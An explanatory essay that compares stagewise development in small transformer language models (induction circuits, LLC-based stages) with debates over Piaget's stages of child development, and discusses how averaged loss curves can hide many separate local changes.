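# Whether a training stage is one reorganization of a neural network or many local changes

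## What is a training stage, and what would make it one change?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set by training. Each training step runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a single number for how wrong the outputs were (the loss), and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers who want to know how a network came to work as it does save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and compare them to see what changed.

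A neural network can go a long time with almost no improvement and then get much better within a short window, so researchers often divide training into stages. A training stage is a period between two boundaries in which, according to the researchers, the network develops in one characteristic way, such as by learning which words commonly follow which.

The word "stage" can mean that the whole network reorganizes at once, with its parts changing because they all belong to one new arrangement, or that several parts change for separate reasons at about the same time. Child psychologists had a similar dispute over Jean Piaget's claim that each stage of a child's thinking rests on one structure. In neural networks, the distinction also matters for monitoring. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that abilities sometimes form abruptly during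 training, and that unwanted behavior could do the same. Someone who monitors training through one overall number is more likely to notice such a change if the whole network reorganizes than if a few small parts change while the rest stay the same.

### Transformers and attention heads

Most of the evidence comes from language models, networks that predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a text. At every position, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the training loss is the average over many positions. Loss is measured in nats. Giving the correct token a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6.

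Modern language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that many later studies use. An embedding turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds its results to it, and a final step converts the total into a score for every possible next token. The running total is called the residual stream, and later layers get information from earlier ones only through it.

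An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by determining which earlier tokens to read from and what to copy forward from them. Heads, layers, embeddings and normalization modules (which rescale the numbers between layers) are components, meaning parts of the network that researchers can study separately.

Heads in the same layer do not feed into one another when the network processes a text; each adds its own output to the stream. Training still links their development, because they all receive updates from the same loss, and the update for one head depends on what the others already contribute. It is therefore hard to tell from the architecture alone whether heads change together.

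### The induction circuit

The best-studied example of components working together is the induction circuit. It continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text, so after A B ... A, it raises the probability of B. For example, if a story mentions the name Dursley several times and the vocabulary splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", the circuit raises the probability of "urs" when "D" appears again.

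1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends, at every position, to the token just before it and copies information about that token forward. The position that holds "urs" now also carries the information that "D" came before it.
2. When "D" turns up again, an induction head in a later layer matches the current token against this stored information. The best match is the earlier "urs", the token that followed "D" last time.
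3. The induction head copies "urs" forward and so raises its score as the next token.

This procedure does not depend on the particular name. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a memorized phrase would not help. They found that when induction heads form, the network gets better at completing a repeated name but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

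An induction head of this type needs information from a head in an earlier layer, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in transformers with at least two attention layers. A network with no attention layers can at best learn bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow the current one. One attention layer adds "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token somewhere in the text changes the odds of what follows the current one. A previous-token head, by contrast, may be useful without any induction head, since attending to the previous token also helps with short common phrases.

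### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a small transformer throughout its training. The network has two attention layers with eight heads each and about 3 million weights. It has no multilayer perceptrons, the layers in standard transformers that process each position separately. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design to compare their results with earlier work on induction heads. They trained the network for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps.

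They placed the stage boundaries at plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how complex the whole network is at its current weights. This gave five stages, LM1 to LM5.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams (short token sequences); use of position |
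| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC only to find the boundaries between stages, and used separate measurements to find out what happened within them. The network's predictions came closest to pure bigram statistics at around step 900. When they set the network's information about token positions to zero, the loss barely changed at checkpoints before step 900 but clearly increased at later ones, so the network must have begun to use position at about that time. Its predictions of common three- and four-token sequences improved sharply during LM2.

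For the induction circuit, they scored individual heads on random sequences by how strongly each attended to the previous token or to the position an induction head would attend to. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 in the first layer became previous-token heads, and heads 1:6 and 1:7 in the second layer became induction heads (the notation is layer:head, with both counted from 0).

The division is fairly stable. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, but LM5 split into two further stages in three of the five runs. The boundaries are approximate, as the authors say. Their position depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much one smooths the LLC curve, whether one measures its slope against training time or its logarithm, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau.

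### What a whole-network boundary leaves open

Such a boundary marks a moment when the complexity of the whole network stopped changing for a while, but it does not show what each component did. The same rise in total complexity could come from one head that changed a lot or from sixteen that each changed a little, and the total can stay level while some components grow more complex and others simpler.

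The induction circuit formed in steps that fit the stage boundaries only loosely. Its heads began to compose during LM2, meaning that heads in the later layer started to read from the part of the residual stream that heads in the earlier layer write to. The circuit did not yet have any measurable effect on the network's outputs. The previous-token scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 then rose through both LM3 and LM4, across the boundary at step 8,500, and the induction heads followed in LM4. So the circuit formed over parts of three stages, while the LLC rose, fell slightly and rose again.

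A one-layer network that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison shows a different kind of mismatch. At step 900, as in the two-layer network, its predictions came closest to bigram statistics, it began to use position, and its predictions of common sequences started to improve. This moment is the first boundary in the two-layer network but the second in the one-layer network, because the one-layer network's LLC dropped between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why it dropped. The two networks developed much the same behavior on the same schedule, but the whole-network measure gives different stage boundaries.

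A network can change internally even while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks in which performance stays flat for a long time and then suddenly improves. During the flat period, the attention patterns were already moving toward those required for the solution.

This does not make the five stages arbitrary. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that large, "macroscopic" changes will show up as separate stages in the LLC curve, and they do not present their list of developments as complete. But finding out whether a stage is one change requires looking at the network's components. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) did this for the same type of network in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, and found that its attention heads develop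 at staggered times within the larger stages.

### Four ways for components to change together

Suppose that several components do change within the same stage. There are at least four possible reasons.

Coincidence means that the components change at about the same time with no link between the changes. For example, two heads might learn different patterns in the data that happen to take a similar number of steps to learn.

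A common driver is one outside cause that changes several components at once. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. If the training program lowers it at step 10,000, many components may change just afterwards without affecting one another.

Dependence means that a change in one component enables or speeds a change in another. For example, induction heads depend on previous-token heads if they can form only once previous-token heads supply them with information.

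The strongest claim, whole structure, is that the components form one organization and that each has its role only within it. The term is a translation of Piaget's.

These possibilities lead to different predictions about the order of changes within a training run, their timing across runs with different random seeds, and what happens when researchers block one component from changing during training.

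| Possibility | Timing within a run | Timing across repeated runs | Effect of blocking one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Changes overlap in no particular order | Each component is early or late on its own | The others change on schedule |
| Common driver | Changes follow soon after the same outside event | All changes move if the event moves; without it they spread out or vanish | The others change on schedule |
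| Dependence | The enabling change begins first | The order holds; a delay in the enabling component delays the dependent one | Delay or failure in the components that depend on it, little effect on those it depends on |
| Whole structure | Components change together; none reaches its final role ahead of the rest | All are early or late together | The change fails or takes another form in all of them |

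The tests in the table give less clear results in practice. Two components that always change near step 7,000 may not be linked, since each could take that long for unrelated reasons. Repeated runs help only if the timing varies between them, because then one can check whether the second component changes late when the first does. Having few checkpoints can also make separate changes look simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their largest models, and warned that finding two changes in the same window is weaker evidence for those models.

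Blocking one component cannot show whether components changed together by coincidence or because of a common driver, since the others would carry on as before in either case. To tell the two apart, one has to find the outside event and change when it happens. For the induction circuit, the obvious candidates are already ruled out. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads and a sharp gain in in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as a text goes on) appear in the same narrow window, and that no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) coincides with it. Hoogland and colleagues used no learning-rate schedule.

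Olsson and colleagues also raised the possibility that the network learns at this point to pass information between layers, and that induction heads are only one of several things this makes possible. This would be a case of dependence, because several components would rely on the same earlier step. It would not be a common driver in the sense used here, because the shared cause is itself a change in the network.

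Two of their experiments show how much the type of intervention matters. In one, they removed induction heads from small networks at test time. In networks with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. This is strong evidence that the networks use these heads, but it is little evidence of how the heads formed. In the other experiment, they changed the architecture so that each head could directly use information about the previous token, which previous-token heads normally supply. In-context learning then appeared earlier in networks with two or more layers, and it appeared in one-layer networks, where it had hardly developed before. This second result is evidence about development, and it is what one would expect if induction heads normally can't form until previous-token heads have.

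Even blocking a component during training can give misleading results when another component duplicates it. The two-layer network has two previous-token heads and two induction heads, so if a researcher blocks one head, the other head of that type may compensate and the stage may look unaffected. Finding no effect from blocking a single head is therefore weak evidence against both dependence and whole structure.

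There is also no sharp line between dependence and whole structure. If A needs B and B needs A, the two already form a small whole, so anyone claiming whole structure has to specify how much of the network it covers. The four heads of the induction circuit could turn out to be one organization while the other twelve heads develop on their own. LM4 would then contain a unified change that does not extend across the network.

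## Did Piaget's stages of childhood rest on one underlying structure?

Jean Piaget (1896–1980) was a Swiss psychologist who gave children small practical problems and asked them to explain their answers. He concluded that thinking develops in stages, and that the abilities in each stage belong together because they share one structure. Psychologists then spent decades testing whether those abilities appear together.

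Most accounts list four stages. Infants in the sensorimotor stage know things by acting on them. Preoperational children, from about two to six, can think about things that aren't present but make characteristic logical mistakes. At about six or seven, children enter the stage of concrete operations and reason logically about things they can see and handle. At about 11 or 12, they enter the stage of formal operations and begin to reason about possibilities. An operation, in Piaget's sense, is an action that a child can carry out and undo in thought, such as putting two groups of beads together and separating them again.

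### Piaget's criteria for a stage

Piaget did not always count the stages in the same way. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, notes that his works after 1936 mostly have three or four, and occasionally five or six. Piaget nevertheless regarded them as natural divisions in a child's development. In 1960 he wrote that stages were not "a product of subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker". Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, quotes this passage and sets out the five criteria by which Piaget hoped to establish that his stages exist:

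- Abilities from different stages appear in the same order everywhere, though the ages may differ. Children in any culture should grasp Euclidean geometry only after topological relations such as inside and outside.
- Each stage has its own total structure, which covers all the operations of that stage.
- The structures of one stage become part of the structures of the next.
- Each stage completes what the previous stages began and prepares the next one.
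- Each stage is a temporary equilibrium, more stable than the one before.

A stage would be a single thing if its skills formed a total structure. A fixed order is not enough, because skills that share no such structure can also develop in a fixed order. Brainerd points out that children everywhere learn to add before they learn to multiply, simply because multiplying involves adding. Any valid test of multiplication also tests addition, so no child can pass the harder test and fail the easier one. He calls this a measurement sequence and thinks many of Piaget's sequences are of this kind.

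Brainerd took the equilibrium criterion more seriously. If children reach a balance, lose it and reach another, new abilities should appear in spurts, with slower development in between. Such spurts would be some evidence that the abilities share a cause. But the research he reviewed found gradual change. Some concrete-operational abilities appear in the preschool years, others develop one by one during elementary school, and a few appear only at the age when formal operations should begin.

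### How one structure could underlie different tasks

A task about nested classes helps to explain what Piaget meant by a structure. *Concrete Operations and Attentional Capacity* (Chapman and Lindenberger, 1989) used a version in which a child sees 13 red plastic figures, ten round and three square, and is asked whether there are more red ones or more round ones. In tasks like this, preschoolers usually choose the larger subgroup, here the round ones. An older child understands that the round figures (A) and the remaining figures (A′) together make up the red ones (B), so that A + A′ = B. The child can also reverse this, B − A′ = A, and so can think of the round figures both as a class of their own and as part of a larger class.

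In the other task, which concerns order, the child sees that stick A is shorter than stick B, and then that B is shorter than C. The experimenter then presents A and C so that the difference in length is not visible, and asks which is longer. The child has to combine the two comparisons: (A < B) + (B < C) = (A < C). Psychologists call this inference transitivity. A related skill, seriation, is arranging objects by size.

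The reasoning has the same form in both tasks. The child combines two elements of a system into a third element of the same system, and can also reverse the combination. Piaget called such a system a grouping. It resembles a mathematical group, a set where any two elements combine to give another element of the set and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Groupings have extra restrictions. For example, adding a class to itself gives only the same class (A + A = A). Piaget described eight groupings for classes and relations and eight parallel ones for space and time.

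Strictly speaking, nested classes and ordered sticks belong to different groupings in the same family. Piaget expected these groupings to work together, and the clearest example is his account of number. In that account, a child counting beads has to treat them as alike, because they belong to one class, and as different, because each has its own place in the count. He therefore expected number to develop out of classification and seriation together.

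For formal operations, Piaget described the total structure in two parts. The first is a lattice of the ways to combine statements. Suppose an adolescent wants to know whether long rods bend. A rod can be long and bending, long and stiff, short and bending, or short and stiff. Hypotheses differ in which of these four cases they allow, so there are 2⁴ = 16 of them. "If a rod is long, it bends," for example, rules out only the long, stiff rod. The sixteen form a lattice because, for any two of them, there is a narrowest hypothesis that allows every case either one allows, and a widest one that allows only the cases both allow.

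The other part is the INRC group, named for identity, negation, reciprocity and correlation. Brainerd explains it with Piaget's snail problem. A snail crawls along a strip of cardboard, and both the snail and the cardboard can move toward or away from a line on the table. Identity changes nothing, negation reverses the snail's direction, reciprocity reverses the cardboard's, and correlation reverses both. Any sequence of these changes has the same result as one of the four. For example, reversing the snail and then the cardboard has the same result as correlation.

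Any change made twice cancels out, and combining any two of N, R and C gives the third. According to Piaget, children at the concrete stage understand that the snail and the cardboard can each go back, but they cannot combine the two reversals. Adolescents understand that moving the cardboard back can make up for the snail's advance without the snail turning around.

In a system like this, each operation is defined by its relations to the others. For example, N is the operation that gives C when combined with R and I when repeated. This is why Piaget spoke of a whole structure.

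### Do the abilities of a stage appear together?

Critics derived a test from this theory, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. One structure underlies the abilities of a stage.
2. Once children have the structure, they can use it in every task that needs it.
3. Children should therefore master all these tasks at about the same time, and a child who is early on one should be early on the others.

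The best-known evidence against a single underlying structure comes from conservation tasks, which test whether children understand that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. An experimenter shows a child two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a different shape, and asks whether they still contain the same amount of clay. The experimenter may also ask whether they still weigh the same and would displace the same amount of water. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, report that children regularly master amount first, then weight, then volume. Piaget himself found long gaps. According to Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, he reported that children do not conserve number before six or seven, amount before eight, or weight before ten.

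Yet the same structure should be enough for all of these tasks. Piaget called such a gap a horizontal décalage. (A vertical décalage is a delay between stages, as when an infant can find the way around a room but can represent the same movements in thought only years later.)

Achenbach and Weisz (1975), in *A Longitudinal Study of Developmental Synchrony between Conceptual Identity, Seriation, and Transitivity*, argued that it is harder for Piaget to explain why children would apply several operations to the same property at different times than why they would master weight later than number, since weight is harder to see. They tested 102 nursery and day-care children twice, six months apart, with simplified tasks for color, number and length. For each property, they checked whether the children understood that it should stay the same (identity), for instance by whether a trick that changed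 it surprised them, whether they could arrange objects in order (seriation), and whether they could make a transitive inference (transitivity). For all three properties, identity came first, then seriation, then transitivity.

After comparing the results with the children's mental ages, Achenbach and Weisz suggested that Piaget had seen these operations emerge together because his tasks demanded verbal skills that children acquire only once all three are available. A test that depends on a late-developing skill can make earlier, separate developments look like a single development.

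Their result does not rule out a link between the operations. Seriation and transitivity both require some grasp of the property involved, and transitivity also requires attention to order, so the earlier abilities may be prerequisites for the later ones. But prerequisites would produce a chain of separate steps, which is not what the critics' version of Piaget's theory predicts.

Studies that gave the same children many tasks support a similar conclusion. Gelman and Baillargeon report that most of these studies failed to find high correlations between abilities. In a 1974 study by Hamel, different number tests correlated with each other at 0.50 to 0.80, and tasks in which children classified objects by several features at once correlated with the number tests at 0.45 to 0.66. Class inclusion, the kind of task with the red and round figures, did not correlate significantly with any of the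 others. This is awkward for Piaget, who derived number partly from classification. Children also conserve number at six or seven but usually do not understand class inclusion until nine or ten.

The evidence for one underlying structure was no better among more closely related tasks. Tuddenham (1971) found a nonsignificant correlation of only 0.28 between seriation and transitive inference. Dimitrovsky and Almy (1975) tested 408 children and found that 134 could arrange objects in order, but only 41 could put them back in order after the experimenter had mixed them up. Kofsky (1966) ranked classification tasks by difficulty, but only 27% of the children individually fitted the ranking. Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues (1979) followed 38 children over time. Thirteen passed class inclusion before conservation of amount, twelve passed it afterwards, and thirteen passed both at the same time.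 Unless the tests misjudged many of these children, neither ability can be a strict prerequisite for the other.

These numbers have limits. A child can fail a task by misunderstanding the question, and unreliable scores lower the correlation even between abilities that develop together. A sample that covers a wide range of ages can also make correlations misleadingly high, because older children do better at almost everything. Still, a low correlation between two closely related tasks is poor support for the idea that both abilities appear when one shared structure develops.

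### Does one structure have to produce synchrony?

Piaget and his defenders questioned whether a shared structure means that children master all the tasks that depend on it at the same time. In 1968, Piaget attributed the delays between tasks to the "resistance of the objects", meaning that some contents are harder to organize than others, even with the same structure. Winstanley considers this incomplete because it does not explain how objects resist, and without that explanation "resistance" is only another name for the delay.

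Children usually manage transitive inferences about length before they manage them about weight. Chapman and Lindenberger explained this delay by noting that children tend to judge weight by size, so they have to overcome a misleading cue before they can apply the reasoning they already use for length. In an earlier experiment, they had found the delay only when the size and weight of the objects varied independently, and not when all the objects were the same size. This is a good defense of Piaget because it identifies a condition under which the delay should vanish, and the experiment found that it did vanish under that condition.

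Culture also affects which concepts children acquire faster. Winstanley describes a 1975 study by Dasen in which Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children from hunting and gathering communities acquired spatial concepts faster than Ebrié children from a farming community in Ivory Coast, while the Ebrié children generally acquired conservation faster. All three groups could still share a structure and differ in where their experience lets them use it. But this doesn't explain the results of Achenbach and Weisz, because the children in their study applied the operations to the same property at different times.

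Another defense distinguishes competence from performance. A child may have an operation and still fail a task because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember. The American psychologists John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill put this into a formula in 1969:

P = Pa × Pb^(1 − k)

P is the probability that the child succeeds at a task. Pa is the probability that the child has the operation, and Pb reflects how easily the task allows the child to use it. The number k rises from 0 to 1 as the child gets better at using the operation regardless of the task. A child who certainly has the operation (Pa = 1) and for whom k is 0.5 succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task with Pb = 0.81, but only 20% of the time on a hard one with Pb = 0.04. One operation can therefore lead to success on two tasks at very different ages.

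The formula makes the defense precise, but a researcher can use it to explain away any delay by choosing a low enough Pb. Testing the theory therefore requires a separate estimate of how hard each task is, or an experiment like Chapman and Lindenberger's that changes the difficulty directly.

In *Stage-Related Properties of Cognitive Development* (1971), Flavell concluded that the abilities of a stage need not develop in strict synchrony, and that many mature only after the stage has ended. An ability usually takes years to develop, from its first appearance under favorable conditions to reliable use wherever it applies. Two abilities can therefore start together and mature at different times, or start at different times and mature together. In another article, Flavell listed conditions under which a child's thinking may be more uniform. For example, it may be more uniform at the beginning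 and end of learning something than in the middle, and in everyday thinking than in formal tests. He thought that development might look more like general stages if psychologists knew where to look, which is a reasonable suggestion for research but not yet evidence for stages.

In Gelman and Baillargeon's reading, Piaget never really claimed, as his critics assumed, that all concrete-operational abilities come from one structure or appear in perfect synchrony. He described some of them as precursors of others and often reported delays between them. The low correlations therefore do not refute the looser idea of a concrete-operational way of thinking. Gelman and Baillargeon nevertheless concluded from the evidence as a whole that there is no major shift from preoperational to concrete-operational thought, and argued for describing each domain separately.

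In Chapman and Lindenberger's model, a structure is the form of the argument that a child gives. One child may say that stick A is longer than stick C because A is on the right, and another that A is longer than C because A is longer than B and B is longer than C. Researchers can classify these forms without assuming that a hidden mental process causes them. Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado argued similarly in *In Defense of Piaget's Theory* (1996) that critics had read Piaget's formal descriptions of reasoning as causes of performance, and so had attributed to him predictions of synchrony that his theory does not make.

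If a structure is only a form of reasoning, the correlation studies do not refute it. But then the structure also cannot explain why a child succeeds at several tasks, and explaining this was the reason for thinking of a stage as one change.

### Do the structures only redescribe the tasks?

Brainerd's main criticism is that explaining behavior by Piaget's stages is circular. He compares the stages to the psychoanalytic claim that a one-year-old sucks his thumb because he is in the "oral stage". If behavior such as thumb-sucking is the only sign of the oral stage, the claim merely repeats what it should explain. Avoiding this requires a way to measure the cause separately from the behavior. Brainerd's example of a better stage theory is Coghill's work on salamander embryos, which linked stages of movement to events in the nervous system that researchers could observe independently.

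Brainerd thinks that Piaget's structures fail this test. They begin as descriptions of tasks, and a description of a task need not match how a child solves it. Even if it does match, it describes the child's behavior without explaining where that behavior came from. He cites a child of nine years and eleven months who could explain the snail problem in detail. The INRC group describes this child's reasoning, but it would be circular to say that the child solved the problem because of the INRC group.

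He also argues that the structures are not unique to their stages. In a number conservation task, the experimenter can lengthen or shorten either of two rows of objects. Changing neither row, only the first, only the second, or both gives the same four transformations as the snail problem. So a structure that is supposed to mark adolescence also describes a task that children solve at six or seven.

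This last argument is weaker than it looks. Although the conservation task fits the INRC group, a child may solve it without combining the four transformations, just by noticing that nobody added or removed anything. But Piaget's defenders must then decide which tasks do need the group, and if they decide by the age at which children solve them, the argument becomes circular again.

Chapman and Lindenberger avoid part of this problem by inferring the form of reasoning from children's explanations as well as from right and wrong answers. But the explanations are still behavior, and the two researchers do not claim to have found its cause. In *Similarities Between Developmental Sequences at Different Age Periods*, Mounoud replied to Brainerd from Geneva, where Piaget had worked. He objected that Brainerd had judged the criteria in isolation from the theory that produced them, and that they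 were not necessarily the right criteria for finding stages.

Mounoud instead looked for a general ability that appears in several areas at once. He proposed that at about six, children become able to divide a whole into abstract units that have no meaning of their own. They need this ability to split words into speech sounds when learning to read, and he thought it also changes how they understand sentences and simple tools.

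Teaching could also explain Mounoud's own evidence. Studies by Alegria, Morais and colleagues found that 17% of six-year-olds could split words into speech sounds after three months of primary school, compared with 70% at the beginning of the second year. Illiterate Portuguese adults did about as well as the children with three months of schooling. Instruction clearly matters, and because children start school at about six, it could change several abilities at once without any common structure. Mounoud accepted that the general ability appears only in tasks that children have encountered, but this makes the ability hard to distinguish from the effects of teaching.

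### Structures within a domain, and abilities that help each other

According to *Theories of cognitive development* (Barrouillet, 2015), horizontal décalages, weak correlations and Brainerd's criticism decisively undermined Piaget's logical structures. Horizontal décalages are cases where children master tasks with the same logical structure at different ages. Many psychologists turned to theories of single abilities such as memory or language. The main exceptions were the neo-Piagetians, who kept the idea of stages but changed its basis.

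The Canadian psychologist Robbie Case proposed structures that each serve one broad domain. At about six, for example, children combine counting with judgments of more and less into a mental number line. This helps them with problems as different as telling the time and predicting which way a balance will tip, because both involve quantity. They need a different structure to understand the intentions of characters in a story.

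Case and other neo-Piagetians also thought that the growth of attention or working memory limits what children can do in every domain. In Chapman and Lindenberger's analysis, a child solving the class inclusion problem has to keep three things in mind at once: the round figures, the other figures and the red ones. The stick problem also requires three, the two comparisons and the conclusion. If children can hold three items in mind from about the same age in both tasks, both abilities become possible then, even if the children learn them separately. The limit would explain why neither ability appears much earlier, and differences in experience would explain why one may appear years after the other.

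Fischer and Bullock reached a similar compromise. They concluded that children do not develop in stages in the traditional sense, because change is gradual and varies across domains and children. But they saw evidence for weaker "levels", when many domains change quickly, at about ages 4, 6 to 7, 10 to 12 and 14 to 16 in middle-class Western children. To detect a new level, they proposed looking for a spurt in a continuous measure, or for a period when a child's results across several tasks become temporarily less stable. They admitted that most researchers had not defined how large a change must be to count as a new level.

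Whether children share a sequence also depends on how specifically one describes the steps. Fischer and Bullock describe one child who first understands the role of "father" in pretend play, and another who first understands "mother". Both later learn to relate the two roles. Their sequences differ in which role comes first, but both children go from understanding one role to understanding a relation between roles.

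Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) gave a very different account in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They wanted to explain why people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. The usual explanation is a single underlying factor, general intelligence, but they showed that the same pattern can arise if separate abilities help each other grow, a process they called mutualism. For instance, a better vocabulary helps a child understand arguments, and understanding arguments helps the child learn more words.

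In their model, the level x of each ability i changes over time according to:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here a is the ability's own growth rate, K is the level it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ measures how much ability j helps ability i. If M is zero, every ability grows to its K and stops. If M is positive, each ability ends up above its K.

If two abilities help each other equally, by an amount m, they stop growing when x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁. Suppose K₁ and K₂ vary equally among children but are uncorrelated. Solving the equations still gives a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²) between the final abilities. For m = 0.2, this is about 0.38, higher than the correlation Tuddenham found between seriation and transitive inference. So even a substantial correlation between abilities does not show that they share a structure.

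Mutualism also differs from a whole structure in that each ability would develop to some extent without the others, whereas in Piaget's account an operation depends on the system it belongs to. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to prevent one ability from developing and see how far the others still developed. They cannot do this with children, but they can do something close to it with the components of a neural network.

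### What would a neural network have to show?

Piaget's claim that each stage has a "whole structure" can still be read in two ways. On the strong reading, the structure is a real organization inside the child that makes the stage's abilities possible. On the weak reading, it is a form the abilities share, whatever caused them and whenever they appeared.

To support the strong reading for a training stage, researchers would first have to find an organization in the network and measure it separately from the improvements it should explain. They have an advantage over Piaget because they can examine a network's weights directly. They would also have to use tests of timing and blocking to show that the components form a whole structure, and that coincidence, a common driver or dependence doesn't explain the pattern. If one component lags behind, researchers would need to predict the reason in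 advance and test it, as Chapman and Lindenberger did with weight. If blocking one component only makes the others develop more slowly or less completely, the result fits mutualism better.

A network's scores on several tasks may improve together because they all depend on one component that develops last, even if the other components changed much earlier. Piaget's verbal tasks may similarly have hidden the order in which children acquired their abilities. Researchers therefore need to track the components as well as the scores. They also need to specify whether they mean a component's first useful contribution or its mature role, since the order in which components develop may differ between the two.

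The weak reading requires only that the components form one pattern of relations by the end of the stage, even if they developed at different times. The induction circuit is a plausible example, since it works the same way on names and on random tokens. For the description to mean anything, the pattern would have to be missing at earlier checkpoints, and a network with the pattern would have to behave differently on some tasks from one without it. But a network could meet all of these conditions through a series of separate local changes.

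## Can one step in a training curve be many separate changes?

Because the training loss is an average, several separate changes at nearby times can look like a single change. Many abrupt changes at scattered times can also add up to a smooth curve.

### How drops disappear in an average, or merge

Suppose a network has 100 skills to learn, and each skill matters for a different 1% of the tokens. Learning a skill takes 100 training steps and lowers the loss on its tokens from 2 nats to 0. If the network learns the skills one after another, the average loss falls by 0.02 nats every 100 steps, in a straight line from 2 to 0 over 10,000 steps. The average curve has no sudden drops, but while the network is learning a skill, the loss on that skill's tokens falls 100 times as fast as the average.

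Now suppose there are four skills, each for a different 5% of the tokens, and each takes 400 steps to learn. The network starts learning them at steps 6,800, 6,900, 7,000 and 7,100. The average loss falls by 0.4 nats between steps 6,800 and 7,500. It falls slowly at the start and end, when the network is learning only one skill, and four times as fast between steps 7,100 and 7,200, when it is learning all four. This curve looks almost the same as the curve for a single skill that matters for 20% of the tokens. If the skills had started 1,000 steps apart, the curve would have shown four separate drops.

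The longer two drops take, the further apart they must be to look separate. Suppose both follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, with sharpness λ and midpoints d steps apart. The rate at which their average falls has two peaks only if λd is greater than about 2.6. A logistic drop takes about 4.4/λ steps to go from 10% to 90% complete, so two drops that each take 1,000 steps look like one if their midpoints are less than about 600 steps apart.

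Changes can also cancel in an average. If half of the tokens improve by 0.30 nats and the other half get worse by 0.28, the average improves by only 0.01. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that once a language model's loss starts to fall more slowly, worse predictions on some examples almost cancel better predictions on others.

### Sharp drops beneath smooth curves

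Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small tasks, each of which was to work out whether the sum of two particular input bits was odd. The network generally learned the more frequent tasks earlier. The loss on each task dropped sharply at its own time, but the drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median drop for a single task. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) points out that an average like this is smooth only if there are many tasks.

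Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed the underlying idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suggested that networks learn in units called quanta, each of which is either learned or not, and that they learn the most frequently useful quanta first. If the frequency with which the k-th quantum is useful is proportional to k^−(α+1), then the loss that remains after n quanta is proportional to n^−α, which is a smooth curve. In their main toy experiment, which had 500 tasks, α was 0.4, so halving the remaining loss takes between five and six times as many quanta.

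Michaud and colleagues were less sure that this describes real language models. In Pythia, a family of public language models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes. They called such tokens polygenic, like traits that depend on many genes. They also said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and admitted that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

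The loss on a token or task that needs two quanta can drop twice. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues gave the network 32 tasks that each combined a private part with a part that all the tasks shared. The answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the private part can be certain of the answer when that part is 0, which is half of the time. The rest of the time, the answer depends on the shared part, and the network can do no better than chance. Its average loss should therefore be half a bit, or about 0.35 nats. The loss on one of the tasks paused near this level, then fell again when the network learned the shared part.

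In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens and fitted a logistic curve to the loss on each token in a validation set. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the smooth validation loss. The drops in loss on individual tokens had similar shapes and differed mainly in when they happened. In repeated runs, the loss on a given token tended to drop at about the same time.

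This is good evidence that the smooth loss hides local drops, but not that each drop is a separate change in the network. Many tokens can improve together because they need the same skill. Also, a single logistic curve captures only the main drop for each token, so the method can't show whether a token's improvement had several causes.

### POLCA: splitting the loss by example and by direction

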